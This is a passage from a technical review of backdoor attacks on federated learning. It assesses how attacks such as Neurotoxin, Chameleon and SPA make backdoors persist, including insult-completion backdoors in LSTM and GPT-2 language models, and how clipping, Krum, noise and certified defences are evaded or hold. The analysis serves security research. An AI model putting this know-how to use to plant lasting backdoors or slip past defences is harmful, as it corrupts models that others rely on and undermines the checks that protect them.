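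A backdoor's lifespan measured on a fixed dataset may not hold in a system whose data change. Users of a keyboard model keep typing new words and topics, and if many of them started to write about restaurants in Astoria, weights that had barely changed would begin to receive regular updates. Restarting training with a higher learning rate would also overwrite the backdoor faster, so the measured lifespan would no longer apply.

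Overwriting stops when training stops, so the backdoor keeps whatever strength it has in the shipped model. A lifespan of 20 rounds is therefore enough for an attacker whose last round falls fewer than 20 rounds before training ends.

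## What makes some backdoors last longer?

If backdoors fade because honest training changes the weights they depend on, an attacker should be able to slow the fading by using weights that honest clients seldom change. The attacker might also teach the model to separate backdoored inputs from the honest data that would correct them, or choose a trigger the model already responds to. Researchers have built attacks based on all three ideas, and each attack tests an explanation of forgetting, because a backdoor should last longer once the supposed cause is removed. The tests rarely isolate that cause, since many of the attacks also change the trigger or the number of rounds the attacker joins.

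### Avoiding the weights that honest clients move most

Most of the length of a combined honest update comes from a small share of the weights. The attack in *Neurotoxin* uses the previous round's update to estimate which weights these are, leaves them unchanged and trains the backdoor into the rest.

In the main experiments, the server selected ten clients per round, and one of them was compromised in each attack round. Every experiment used norm clipping. The shortest attack lasted 40 rounds because the ordinary baseline attack needed that many to reach 100% backdoor accuracy on every trigger.

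The main task was next-word prediction on Reddit posts with an LSTM. The backdoors made the model complete common phrases with insults. After 40 rounds of attack ended, the baseline backdoor's accuracy on the first set of triggers fell below 50% in 11 rounds and reached zero in 24. The Neurotoxin backdoor stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170.

The advantage depended heavily on how long the attack had lasted. Each cell below gives the baseline's lifespan first and Neurotoxin's second:

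| Trigger phrases | 40 attack rounds | 60 attack rounds | 80 attack rounds | 100 attack rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People from named places | 11 / 67 | 18 / 110 | 44 / 197 | 55 / 235 |
| People of named skin colours | 17 / 70 | 25 / 105 | 78 / 123 | 108 / 173 |
| Roads in named places | 18 / 54 | 63 / 147 | 124 / 235 | 159 / 173 |

On the first set of phrases, going from 40 to 100 attack rounds made the baseline backdoor last five times as long, nearly the same gain as switching to Neurotoxin at 40 rounds. On the third set, Neurotoxin's advantage had almost vanished by 100 attack rounds. Its backdoor's lifespan on that set also fell from 235 to 173 rounds when the attacker took part in 20 more rounds. Theories of forgetting don't predict this drop, so lifespans probably vary by tens of rounds from run to run.

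The researchers also shortened the trigger from three words to one common word. With 80 attack rounds, this cut the baseline backdoor's life from 78 rounds to 32, while Neurotoxin's barely changed, from 123 to 122. Neurotoxin made the one-word backdoor last longer, but the baseline could also insert it, contrary to the researchers' claim that earlier attacks cannot insert one-word triggers at all.

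Neurotoxin helped little on some other tasks, including those using film reviews, handwritten letters and digits, and the language model GPT-2. The backdoors on film reviews and GPT-2 were easy to plant even with the baseline. On the handwriting task, honest clients had little data related to the backdoor. This fits the explanation, because avoiding honest updates can't help much if those updates weren't erasing the backdoor.

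The attack worked best when it excluded between 1% and 5% of the weights, which left at least 95% available for the backdoor rather than only a few neglected ones. Excluding more soon shortened the backdoor's lifespan. With 80 attack rounds and 25% of the weights excluded, the backdoor for the second set of phrases lasted 4 rounds, compared with 78 for the baseline. The researchers reason that so tight a constraint makes the backdoor too hard to train.

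### What the curvature measurements support

To explain the longer lifespans, the researchers measured the curvature of the loss after inserting each backdoor. The top eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction, and the trace is the sum over all directions:

| | CIFAR-10, baseline | CIFAR-10, Neurotoxin | Sentiment140 (tweets), baseline | Sentiment140, Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
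| Top eigenvalue | 899.37 | 210.14 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Trace | 2,331.11 | 667.91 | 0.097 | 0.027 |
| Lifespan | 116 | 405 | 278 | 416 |

On both tasks, the flatter backdoor lasted longer. The curvature measured here is that of the attacker's loss on poisoned data, and it determines how much a given change in the weights damages the backdoor. The decay formula of Sun and colleagues instead uses the curvature of the honest clients' losses, which determines how strongly later training pushes the weights back. A backdoor can therefore last because its weights stay put or because it still works after they move. *Neurotoxin* aims at the first effect, but these measurements support the second.

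When the server added a little random noise to all weights, the baseline backdoor's lifespan fell from 17 to 13 rounds and Neurotoxin's from 70 to 41. The researchers argue that noise hurts Neurotoxin more because it disturbs weights that honest clients would have left alone, while the baseline's weights were already changing.

*PerDoor* tested whether weights that have varied little continue to do so. Its attacker watches the global model for a number of rounds and picks weights that have varied little and matter little for the main task. In later rounds, these weights still varied much less on average than the others. In the main setting, about 4.0 million of the network's 9.8 million weights met both conditions, so here too the backdoor had many weights available to it.

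The paper claims 10.5 times the persistence of traditional attacks. This figure compares its attack's backdoor accuracy, averaged over 5,000 rounds, with that of a single-shot attack using a fixed pixel pattern, so it doesn't measure how much longer the backdoor lasts. If the figure is a ratio of two averages, the traditional attack averaged at most 9.5%, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Almost any surviving backdoor would look many times better against a baseline that low. The ratio was 6.4 against an attacker who had poisoned repeatedly until the model was stable.

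The comparison also changed the trigger. PerDoor computes a separate perturbation for each image, as in an adversarial example, and such images can fool a model that has no backdoor. When the researchers kept these triggers but dropped the restriction to chosen weights, the backdoor still persisted reasonably well, though less than with the full method. Because both versions used the same kind of trigger, this result supports some benefit from choosing weights that change little during training, but not a tenfold one.

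### The function of a weight matters too

Choe, Park and colleagues (2025), in *SDBA*, planted backdoors in one layer of a language model at a time and found large differences between layers. A rule based only on how much weights move does not distinguish between layers.

In their LSTM, the layer that passes each word into the network's memory took up the backdoor best but lost it quickly. The layer that carries context from one word to the next was a poor target by itself, but poisoning both layers made the backdoor last longer. Excluding frequently changed weights helped in the first layer, where excluding 80% worked best. In the second layer, excluding any weights made the backdoor fade sooner. Neurotoxin's results had suggested that excluding even a quarter of the weights is harmful, but that test applied one rule to the whole model.

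In GPT-2, the best target was the first linear part of the feed-forward layers, which other research links to recognising patterns in the input. There, excluding frequently changed weights did not help. Choe and colleagues suggest that honest updates do not easily overwrite the backdoor because the model is so large. With only 30 attack rounds and no defence, even the baseline kept its accuracy above 50% for 355 rounds.

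Size alone is an unlikely explanation, because Dai and Li saw the opposite effect with a deeper image network. When they replaced an 18-layer network with a 34-layer one, the baseline's lifespan at a 40% threshold fell from 215 rounds to 13, and Neurotoxin's fell from 221 to 7. GPT-2 also differed from the LSTM in that Choe and colleagues fine-tuned it from pretrained weights rather than training it from scratch, and fine-tuning may simply move the weights less.

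### Teaching the model to tell poisoned and honest images apart

Dai and Li found that a backdoor for cars lasted longer when they removed images of ordinary cars from honest clients' data, which suggests that this data affects how long a backdoor lasts. If the model represents the attacker's cars and ordinary cars in much the same way, honest clients' training on ordinary cars also corrects the backdoor.

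They tested this by varying the share of poisoned images in the attacker's training batches. A larger share lowered the backdoor's average accuracy and shortened its lifespan. With few ordinary images for comparison, the model never learned what set the poisoned ones apart. This may also explain some of the forgetting in the early boosted attack by Bhagoji and colleagues, in which the attacker trained only on its own goal.

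Their attack, Chameleon, deliberately enlarges the difference. It works on the network's internal representation, the list of numbers the network computes from an image before assigning a label. The attacker trains the network to represent poisoned images like honest images of the target class and unlike honest images of their true class, then trains the final labelling step separately. Afterwards, honest training on the true class should do less damage to the backdoor, and honest training on the target class should help maintain it.

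Dai and Li compared Chameleon with the baseline, Neurotoxin and the attack from *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, which takes expected honest updates into account during training. They used norm clipping throughout, with one compromised client in each attack round. For cars in front of striped walls, Chameleon's backdoor had a lifespan of 1,106 rounds, against 283 for the best of the other three attacks. For cars with racing stripes, the lifespans were 264 and 70 rounds. The stripes vary more in colour and position than the walls do, which Dai and Li think makes them harder to gather into one compact group. A backdoor that used an artificial pattern also faded sooner when the pattern's pixels moved from image to image than when they were fixed.

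The size of the advantage depended on how the researchers divided the data. For a CIFAR-100 backdoor that triggers on bicycles against a black background, they made the client data progressively more uneven. Lower values of α mean less even data:

| Attack | Lifespan at α = 0.9 | Lifespan at α = 0.5 | Lifespan at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 661 | 261 | 393 |
| *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* | 229 | 193 | 137 |
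| Neurotoxin | 112 | 230 | 214 |

Chameleon lasted almost six times as long as Neurotoxin at α = 0.9, but only 13% longer at α = 0.5. Dai and Li point out that an attacker with uneven data may lack images of the two classes it needs, and suggest it could collect some elsewhere. A shortage of images would explain why Chameleon's lifespan fell, but not why Neurotoxin's doubled. Neurotoxin may have lasted longer because fewer honest clients had bicycle images, so fewer of them corrected the backdoor.

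FedProx is a training method that adds a penalty to keep each client's model close to the global model. In five of the six comparisons, the backdoor lasted longer under FedProx than under plain averaging, and the lifespan of Chameleon's backdoor at α = 0.9 rose from 661 rounds to 1,522. This is expected if honest clients' updates overwrite the backdoor, because the penalty shortens the steps those clients take.

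### Combining parts of a trigger

Liu and colleagues attribute forgetting to an incomplete backdoor. The distributed attack of Xie and colleagues gives each malicious client one part of the pixel pattern. Liu and colleagues instead give each client a different combination of parts, using every combination except the empty one and the complete pattern. Four parts give 2⁴ − 2 = 14 combinations, so the attack uses 14 malicious clients. They expect the model to learn how the parts belong together and therefore recognise the whole pattern more reliably.

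They report backdoor accuracy 120 rounds after the attack:

| Dataset | All combinations | Separate parts |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.52% | 64.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.52% | 70.72% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 57.78% | 0.95% |

The two attacks altered about the same total number of pixels, but one sent 14 scaled updates over 14 rounds and the other sent four over four rounds. Every scaled update pushes the global model towards a backdoored one, so altering the same number of pixels does not make the attacks equally strong.

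Liu and colleagues therefore ran the older attack over 14 rounds too, once with its original four clients and once with 14. With four clients, the longer attack persisted better than the original but not as well as the full combinations. Both the extra rounds and the combined triggers seem to help, so the triggers account for only part of the improvement in the table. Spreading the parts over 14 clients had no consistent effect.

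To support their explanation, they plotted how far the network separates clean images from the same images with the trigger. The separation shrank more slowly under the new attack. However, they measured it on a two-dimensional map made with t-SNE, a visualisation method that does not reliably preserve distances, so the plots are more an illustration of the explanation than a test of it.

The server's learning rate in these experiments was only 0.1, so the 120 rounds overwrote the backdoor at most about as much as 12 rounds of plain averaging would have.

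### Triggers that resemble the target class

The attack in *SPA* also works on the internal representation. Ordinary backdoor training links a trigger directly to a label. *SPA* argues that the model then learns the trigger as a separate task, which honest training can erase without disturbing anything else. Its attacker instead makes the model represent images with the trigger in nearly the same way as real images of the target class. The attacker also optimises the trigger by searching for a perturbation that already pushes the current global model towards that class.

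The claim of more than 90% success for over 900 rounds comes from a test with three malicious clients among 100 and no defence. The server selected the malicious clients at random during a 100-round window, so at ten clients per round they would have sent about 30 poisoned updates in total. Most of the other attacks in the test faded quickly, but the earlier A3FL attack persisted about as well. A3FL optimises its trigger to survive in a model trained to unlearn it, and does not align representations.

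What the two durable attacks share is an optimised trigger, and SPA's own ablation points the same way. The researchers removed parts of the method and measured backdoor accuracy at the end of the attack window on CIFAR-10:

- Ordinary backdoor training scored 67.03%.
- Aligned representations with a fixed trigger scored 68.05%.
- Adding trigger optimisation raised the score to 94.37%.
- A further constraint, which keeps the trigger's features consistent with the target class, raised it to 99.91%.

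Alignment alone added about one percentage point. The ablation measured insertion, so alignment could still matter more for persistence, but A3FL's success is a reason to doubt that alignment is essential. The missing baseline is also a problem for optimised triggers, because Dao and colleagues found that they can fool a clean model, and honest training cannot overwrite a weakness that existed before the attack.

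*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* appears to take the opposite approach. Its attacker optimises the trigger to make the backdoor task more distinct from the main task, so that honest updates for the main task interfere less with the backdoor. Yet it too reports a backdoor that stayed stable for more than 1,000 rounds.

The two explanations are compatible if a durable backdoor must be distinct from the honest data that contradict it and close to the honest data that support it. Dai and Li found this relation with cars and birds. But both attacks optimise their triggers, so their long lifespans cannot show which form of closeness or distinctness matters.

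### Which lifespans can be compared?

The main results come from quite different tests. The last column gives the result for the new attack, with other attacks from the same test in brackets:

| Source | Dataset | Attack rounds | Attackers per attack round | Clipping | Threshold | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neurotoxin* | Reddit | 40 | 1 | Yes | 50% | 67 (baseline 11) |
| *Neurotoxin* | Reddit | 100 | 1 | Yes | 50% | 235 (baseline 55) |
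| Choe and colleagues | Reddit | 100 | 1 | Yes | 50% | 107 (Neurotoxin 61) |
| *Neurotoxin* | CIFAR-100 | 200 | 1 | Yes | 50% | 1,723 (baseline 943) |
| Dai and Li | CIFAR-100 | 150 | 1 | Yes | 50% | 661 (Neurotoxin 112, baseline 133) |
| Dai and Li | CIFAR-10, striped walls | 230 | 1 | Yes | 50% | 1,106 (best other attack 283) |
| *SPA* | Images | Window of 100 | 0 to 3, at random | No | 90% | More than 900 (A3FL comparable) |
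| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 14 | 1 | No | None | 79.5% accuracy after 120 rounds (separate parts 70.7%) |
| *PerDoor* | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 1 | No | None | 10.5 times the average accuracy of a fixed trigger |

Comparisons within a row are the fairest, because the attacks faced the same data, model and honest clients. In the last two rows, though, the attacks differ in more than one way. Comparisons between rows can be very misleading. In Choe and colleagues' test, their own attack lasted 107 rounds and Neurotoxin lasted 61, but comparing that 107 with Neurotoxin's 235 rounds on Reddit would make Neurotoxin look better.

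Both Reddit tests used 100 attack rounds, one attacker per round, clipping and similar trigger phrases about people from particular countries. Yet the backdoor in the rerun lasted only about a quarter as long as in the original test, barely longer than the original baseline's 55 rounds. Choe and colleagues' formula counts lifespan from the first attack round, while their text counts it from the end of the attack. This discrepancy probably doesn't explain the gap, because under the formula their undefended baseline, which lasted 36 rounds at a threshold of only 3%, would have fallen below that threshold while the attacker was still active. Differences in the clipping bound or in the honest clients' training are more plausible causes.

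Their results also show signs of run-to-run variation. At the 3% threshold, Neurotoxin lasted 118 rounds without any defence and 166 with clipping, while their own attack lasted 166 and 218. Clipping should weaken an attack, but both backdoors lasted longer with it. This could happen if clipping also shortened honest updates, but ordinary variation might produce the same pattern. Either possibility makes their attack's advantage of about 50 rounds over Neurotoxin hard to interpret.

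Neurotoxin's results on CIFAR-100 differ even more. Its backdoor lasted 1,723 rounds in the original paper but only 112 in Dai and Li's test, slightly less than the baseline. The original experiment relabelled one ordinary class as another and divided the data among 1,000 clients, while Dai and Li targeted images of a few unusual bicycles and used 100 clients. Their result therefore shows that Neurotoxin's advantage depends on the task, but it does not refute the original result. With two other triggers, Dai and Li found that Neurotoxin's backdoors lasted about 50% longer than the baseline's.

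*SPA* includes another rerun, in which one malicious client was selected about ten times. On CIFAR-10 without a defence, ordinary backdoor training reached 67.03%, Neurotoxin 63.79% and Chameleon 48.78%. These figures are from the end of the attack window, so they don't measure persistence, but they suggest that attacks designed to last can take longer to plant. The Neurotoxin researchers also expect their constraint to slow training, and they found a smaller benefit when the attacker had few rounds.

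All of these reruns come from researchers presenting a rival attack, and in each paper the new attack did best. These researchers had more reason to tune their own attack than the others. Dao and colleagues, and Lachnit and Karame, each ran several attacks under one protocol and had no attack of their own to promote. Both groups found that learning rates strongly affect the results, so a ranking of attacks may hold only for one set of training choices.

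### Why few-shot lifespans don't measure model replacement

Most of the figures for how long backdoor accuracy stays above 50% come from attacks that lasted between 40 and 230 rounds under norm clipping. The original model-replacement attack needs one round and a large scaled update, which clipping would prevent. The two attacks can leave different backdoors behind, even if both end with 100% backdoor accuracy.

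The linear model of overwriting shows why. Suppose that every poisoned round adds the same displacement in two directions, and that honest clients then remove 5% per round in one and 0.5% in the other. After T poisoned rounds, the displacement in a direction with removal rate a is proportional to

[1 − (1 − a)^T] / a

- After one round, the two directions hold equal shares.
- After 40 rounds, the slowly erased direction holds 68% of the total.
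- After 100 rounds, it holds 80%.

During a long attack, honest training has time to remove the fragile parts of the backdoor while the attacker keeps adding to the durable ones. This would help explain why the baseline on Reddit lasted five times as long after 100 attack rounds as after 40, although it used no special technique. A single-shot attack gets no such filtering, but it may start with a larger displacement because no bound limits its update. The few-shot figures could therefore overestimate or underestimate how long a model-replacement backdoor lasts.

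*PerDoor* is the closest to a direct test, since its attacker scaled one update for full replacement with no clipping. However, it used IID data and only one dataset, and it reports average accuracy instead of a lifespan. Liu and colleagues also scaled the malicious updates. They call their attack single-shot because each client sends one update, but it is few-shot by the usual count because the poisoning lasts 14 rounds. Dai and Li used an exact single-shot replacement to identify which honest images erase a backdoor, then tested Chameleon only in longer attacks under clipping. The single-shot results therefore support their explanation, but the lifespan of 1,106 rounds comes from the longer attacks.

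## Do limits on update size and other server defences stop the attack?

Model replacement needs one very long update, so the most direct defence is a limit on length. Under norm clipping, the server shrinks any update u that is longer than a bound M to length M and keeps its direction:

u becomes u / max(1, ‖u‖/M)

The server then multiplies every update by η/n, so one client can move the global model by at most ηM/n in a round, whatever γ it uses. The replacement fraction therefore has a ceiling too:

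ρ ≤ ηM / (n ‖X − G^t‖)

Suppose that n/η = 100, M = 10 and X is 0.5 away from G^t. At γ = 20 the attacker's update has length 10, and a larger γ doesn't help because the server cuts off the excess. The global model moves by at most 0.1, so ρ can't exceed 0.2. Full replacement in one round is possible only if the attacker can find a backdoored model within 0.1 of G^t.

Clipping therefore stops a single scaled update from planting any backdoor that needs a change longer than ηM/n. The protection this gives depends on how small a change can create a backdoor and on whether the attacker can submit more updates in later rounds.

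### Clipping on handwritten digits

Sun tested clipping on digits from EMNIST, a handwriting dataset, with 3,383 users who each held about 100 images. The server selected 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify 7s as 1s only when certain target users had written them. A typical test had 30 target users with about 300 images between them.

In the clipping tests, one attacker took part in every round, which corresponds to 3.3% of users being malicious. The attacker knew the limit on update size, M, and kept its scaled update within it. With M set to 10, 5 or 3, the attacker's update before scaling could be no larger than about 0.33, 0.17 or 0.1, respectively. Setting M to 3 mitigated the attack with almost no effect on main-task accuracy, but setting it to 5 was not enough on its own.

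The defence interfered so little with ordinary learning because honest updates were short. In most rounds, 90% of them had a length below 2, so a bound of 3 left nearly all of them unchanged. If honest updates varied more in length, a bound low enough to stop the attacker might also slow ordinary learning.

The attack also weakened when fewer than 1% of users were malicious, and when the number of target users rose from 10 to 50. Sun gives two reasons why more target users weaken it. More handwriting styles are harder to fit into the model without harming the main task, and honest clients' correctly labelled 7s can repair the damage.

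Sun then combined a bound of 5 with a small amount of Gaussian noise on every weight. This weakened the attack further without hurting main-task accuracy much. The amount of noise is unclear, because 0.025 is the variance in the text but the standard deviation in the figure.

It matters whether 0.025 is the noise's standard deviation or its variance. Independent noise with standard deviation σ on each weight moves the model by about σ along any single direction, including the backdoor's. A clipped attacker can add 0.17 in a round. If the server adds the noise after averaging, a standard deviation of 0.025 is about a seventh of that, while a variance of 0.025 means a standard deviation of about 0.16, nearly as large as the attacker's whole step.

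### Edge-case backdoors under the same defences

Wang and colleagues replied to this study in 2020 with edge-case backdoors, which target rare inputs. They report that attackers who control 0.5–1% of clients can plant these backdoors in models for five image and text tasks. They tested the attack against norm clipping, added noise and three rules that replace the plain average: Krum, Multi-Krum and RFA, a kind of median. One attacker took part in every tenth round.

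Attackers who controlled their own training and tuned it carefully got past all five defences. The clipping bound on EMNIST was 2, tighter than Sun's 3. The two studies used different networks, so the lengths aren't strictly comparable, but the result shows that a bound near the length of honest updates does not always stop the attack.

Even attackers who only poisoned their data could defeat clipping and RFA. Both defences slowed the insertion, but the attackers planted the backdoor gradually over many rounds. Krum and Multi-Krum stopped this weaker attack on CIFAR-10, but of the two, only Krum stopped it when the task was classifying the sentiment of tweets. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and do not claim that their attacks defeat every defence.

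They also found that smaller networks were harder to backdoor. Shrinking the network could therefore serve as a defence, but it also lowered main-task accuracy.

Their theoretical argument links backdoors to adversarial examples. Informally, if small changes to the inputs can fool a network, then a small change to its weights can give it a backdoor. The proof alters one layer so that the network treats each targeted input like its adversarial version, while its outputs for ordinary data stay the same. The size of the weight change is at most

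ε√k / s

- ε is the largest input change that the adversarial examples need.
- k is the number of targeted inputs.
- s is the smallest singular value of the layer's activations on all the data. It is small when the layer represents some examples in nearly redundant ways.

The theorem matters for clipping because a small enough weight change fits under any bound that still allows learning. But it requires the layer's activations for all the examples, ordinary and targeted, to be linearly independent, so the layer needs at least as many units as there are examples. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training images. The theorem also proves only that a backdoored model exists. Federated training might not reach it, and honest updates might overwrite it.

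Wang and colleagues also prove that checking a network for backdoors is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. This is a worst-case result, and a server might still be able to check the models people train in practice.

### How repetition gets around a bound

The linear model of overwriting can explain why clipping worked for Sun and failed for Wang and colleagues. Suppose that a clipped attacker adds a displacement of at most d = ηM/n each time it takes part, always in the same direction. It takes part once every f rounds, and honest training removes a fraction a of the displacement per round. Just after each attack, the displacement settles at a ceiling of

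d / [1 − (1 − a)^f]

With d = 0.1, the ceilings are:

| Share removed per round | Attacker in every round | Attacker in every tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 5% | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5% | 20 | 2.0 |

If a backdoor needs a displacement of 0.5, one clipped update can't plant it in any of these six cases, but repeated updates can in three of them. An attacker who appears in every tenth round can build up more than enough displacement if honest training removes only 0.5% of it per round, but even an attacker who appears in every round fails if honest training removes half.

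Training on honest clients' correctly labelled 7s probably removed Sun's backdoor quickly, while edge-case backdoors should fade slowly. This explanation fits both studies' results, though neither measured how quickly the backdoors faded.

Sun showed that a well-chosen limit on update size can stop the scaled attacks known in 2019, even from an attacker who returns in every round, when honest clients' data contradict the backdoor. But Wang and colleagues showed that the same kind of limit can fail against patient attackers who target rare inputs. *Neurotoxin* also shows that clipping alone doesn't prevent repeated poisoning, since its attacks over 40 or more rounds planted backdoors despite clipping.

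### Medians and Krum

A server can also replace the average with a rule that gives extreme values less influence, such as the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value of the updates for each weight. If four honest clients send 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and the attacker sends 100, the average is 20.2 and the median is 0.3. If the attacker sent 10,000 instead, the median would still be 0.3, so a single attacker gains nothing from a larger scaling factor.

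The median also discards information found in only a minority of clients' data. In the 2018 word-prediction test, it lowered main-task accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% with no attacker present. One possible reason is that when fewer than half the clients in a round use a word, most updates to its embedding are zero, so the median is zero and the model learns nothing about that word. Using the median with secure aggregation would also require a different protocol, because secure aggregation computes sums.

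Krum selects one client's model instead of combining all the clients' models. It adds up each model's distances to the closest other models and keeps the model with the lowest total. A heavily scaled update lies far from the others, so Krum would normally reject it. But if Krum selects a poisoned model that isn't an outlier, that model fully replaces the global model without any scaling, because no honest updates dilute it.

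The 2018 paper tested Krum with 1,000 clients in one round and found that an attacker who controlled a tiny fraction of them was very likely to have their model selected. Wang and colleagues also found that Krum could strengthen their attack. So Krum blocks the scaled update, but it doesn't reliably block replacement. The selected model can also leak information about its owner's data, which averaging would have mixed with information from other clients.

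Krum can also be unfair to honest clients with unusual data. Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients correctly labelled pictures of Southwest Airlines planes, the same kind of picture that the attacker mislabelled. Krum never selected any of the ten clients' models. Multi-Krum, which averages several selected models, accepted them only when more than one of these clients appeared in the same round.

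In another test, an honest client held 588 correctly labelled pictures of planes from a different airline, WOW. Krum kept the backdoor out but also excluded this client, and the global model did poorly on the client's pictures. Without a defence, the model learned them but also acquired the backdoor.

More elaborate outlier detection does not settle the matter, since the 2018 researchers also showed that an attacker could evade several plausible anomaly detectors.

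### Noise and differential privacy

Participant-level differential privacy is a formal guarantee that adding or removing one client barely changes what the training process produces. The server provides it by clipping every update and adding random noise to the average. This protects the privacy of honest clients and also limits how much each malicious client can influence the model.

The 2018 researchers tested the attack against clipping and noise on word prediction, with 1,000 clients per round. The backdoor remained effective when the attacker controlled at least 50 of the clients (5%) in a single round. Clipping weakened the attack more than noise did. Some backdoors still reached 25% accuracy at a noise level of 0.1, but five of the ten trigger sentences needed updates larger than 15, the clipping bound the researchers used in their noise tests.

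When update size is limited, attackers can move the global model further by acting together. With a bound of 15 and a plain average over 1,000 clients, one attacker can move the model by 0.015, while 50 attackers can move it by 0.75. This is slightly more than the distance of 0.67 between G^t and X in the earlier "delicious" backdoor.

Settings strict enough to defeat the backdoor also greatly reduced main-task accuracy. Sun avoided most of this loss by adding less noise than a meaningful privacy guarantee requires, and calls the method "weak" differential privacy. Wang and colleagues found that such noise could stop an edge-case backdoor on CIFAR-10 but lowered overall accuracy. As the noise increased, accuracy on correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes fell more than accuracy on ordinary ones. Noise can thus work against repeated poisoning, but it reduces accuracy most for clients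 with rare data.

### A certificate for a one-round attack

The evidence for the defences so far is experimental, so a new attack could overturn it. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) instead offers a mathematical guarantee against scaled updates sent in a single round. Some of these researchers also developed the distributed backdoor attack.

In this defence, the server clips the global model after averaging, not the separate updates. If the norm of the model's weights exceeds a bound B, the server scales the weights down until their norm equals B, then adds Gaussian noise and sends the result to the clients. After the last round, it makes many noisy copies of the final model (1,000 in the experiments), and a vote among their predictions determines the label for each input. None of these steps requires the server to see an individual update, so the method should be compatible with secure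 aggregation.

The noise makes the guarantee possible because it turns the clean model and the poisoned one from single points into distributions of models. If the two distributions overlap enough, the vote must give the same label in both cases. The server can then certify that the label for a particular input is the one an unpoisoned training run would have given.

The certificate holds for triggers up to a certain size, measured as the length of the change that the attacker makes to each poisoned training example. For one attacker, this certified radius is

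radius = (σ / γc) √(V / P)

- σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the attack round.
- γ is the scaling factor.
- c combines the attacker's weight in the average, the amount and learning rate of its training, its share of poisoned examples, and a constant for how strongly the data affect training.
- V measures how clearly the winning label beats the runner-up in the vote.
- P reflects the honest rounds after the attack.

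Doubling the factor γ halves the radius. Several identical attackers in the same round also reduce it in proportion to their number. The method doesn't cap γ, so a large enough γ makes the certificate useless, although a separate limit on update length could prevent this.

Later rounds should help, because each round of honest training, clipping and noise brings the distributions of the clean and poisoned models closer together. The formula accounts for this by multiplying P by 2Φ(B/σ) − 1 in every later round, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and B and σ are that round's values. Each factor is below 1, so P falls towards zero and the radius grows without limit.

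In the experiments, however, more rounds did not increase the largest certified radius. Xie and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, but exact arithmetic would barely help. For MNIST, B was 3.1 in the round after the default attack and σ was 0.01, a ratio of 310. At that ratio, the factor differs from 1 by less than 10^−20,000, so no realistic number of rounds would noticeably increase the radius.

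A ratio of 2 would make the factor about 0.95, and 100 rounds would enlarge the radius tenfold. But the noise on each weight would then be half the maximum length of the entire model. The paper's MNIST classifier has about 7,800 weights, so the total noise would be roughly 44 times as long as the model, making it useless. The formula therefore shows a substantial benefit from later rounds only when the noise is too high for the model to work. In the paper's experiments, however, the poisoned and clean models moved closer together after the attack, so the bound probably understates the benefit of honest training.

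The proof also assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. Xie and colleagues tested only logistic regression, a much simpler model, on two handwriting datasets and the loan data. The constant they used in the experiments covers changes to the input but not to the label, so the certificate as computed doesn't cover semantic backdoors, which change only the labels.

CRFL gives a guarantee against single-shot replacement, but only under these narrow conditions. Xie and colleagues suggest extending it to repeated attacks by applying the analysis to each attack in turn, but they did not test this.

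### Combining two kinds of defence

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hammer and Anvil* that most defences fail because they handle either large or small changes to the model, but not both. Clipping, medians and outlier detection limit updates that differ greatly from honest ones, but let smaller changes through. Fine-tuning the global model on clean data can erase small changes, but it can't erase a strongly planted backdoor without damaging the main task. The paper therefore combines one defence of each kind.

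Fenaux and colleagues tested server defences on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and an unusually strong attacker, who knows the defence, its settings and every honest update before sending a malicious one. They counted a defence as broken when attack success exceeded 50%. Norm clipping alone failed against one attacker, who reached 90.5% attack success while main-task accuracy stayed at 87.9%. They say any bound tight enough to stop this attacker would have greatly reduced main-task accuracy.

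They then added fine-tuning on 2,000 clean images, or 4% of the training set:

| Defence | Attackers needed without fine-tuning | Attackers needed with fine-tuning | Attack success with fine-tuning | Main-task accuracy with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% (8 attackers) | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% (8 attackers) | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% (8 attackers) | 79.6% |
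| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% (4 attackers) | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% (2 attackers) | 79.1% |

FLAME groups updates by direction, clips them and adds noise. Multi-Metrics keeps the updates that score lowest on several measures of distance from the rest. Median of means averages the updates in random groups and takes the median of the group averages. Fine-tuning without any of these defences failed to stop one attacker.

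Three combinations of defences resisted the attack with eight attackers out of 20, the largest number tested, and also on non-IID CIFAR-10 data and on MNIST. Some gave only partial protection, since with the Multi-Metrics combination the model still gave the attacker's label to over a third of the triggered images. Main-task accuracy with each of the three was also below the 83.0% that Fenaux and colleagues measured with one attacker and no defence.

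Ordinary model replacement did much worse than the adaptive attacks. With eight attackers, its success rate was 3.3% under the combination with Multi-Metrics, 3.9% under the one with FLAME and 21.7% under the one with Krum. These defences therefore handle the original scaled attack well, though the combination with Krum is less effective, and the adaptive results suggest that they also resist attackers who return throughout training.

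The adaptive tests may not represent the worst case, however, because the direction of a change matters as well as its size. Fenaux and colleagues rely on size when they argue that the best attack on the first defence must also be the best attack on the combination, since a larger change is harder to remove. A backdoor of the same size could survive fine-tuning better if it lay in directions that clean data barely affect. *Neurotoxin*'s attack, which avoids the weights that honest clients change most, succeeded less than 4% of the time against the combinations, but it was not adapted to them.

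### Training honest clients to ignore triggers

*FedBAP* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) places its defence mainly on the clients rather than the server. Each honest client searches for a small pattern that could act as a backdoor trigger, adds it to some of its images and trains the model to label them correctly anyway. The server adjusts the strength of this training over time.

They used 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and selected ten clients per round. The defence started at round 100 of 200. The table gives average attack success over the last 20 rounds on mildly non-IID CIFAR-10 data with a ResNet-18 network, and main-task accuracy under the BadNets attack:

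| Defence | BadNets | LP | A3FL | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
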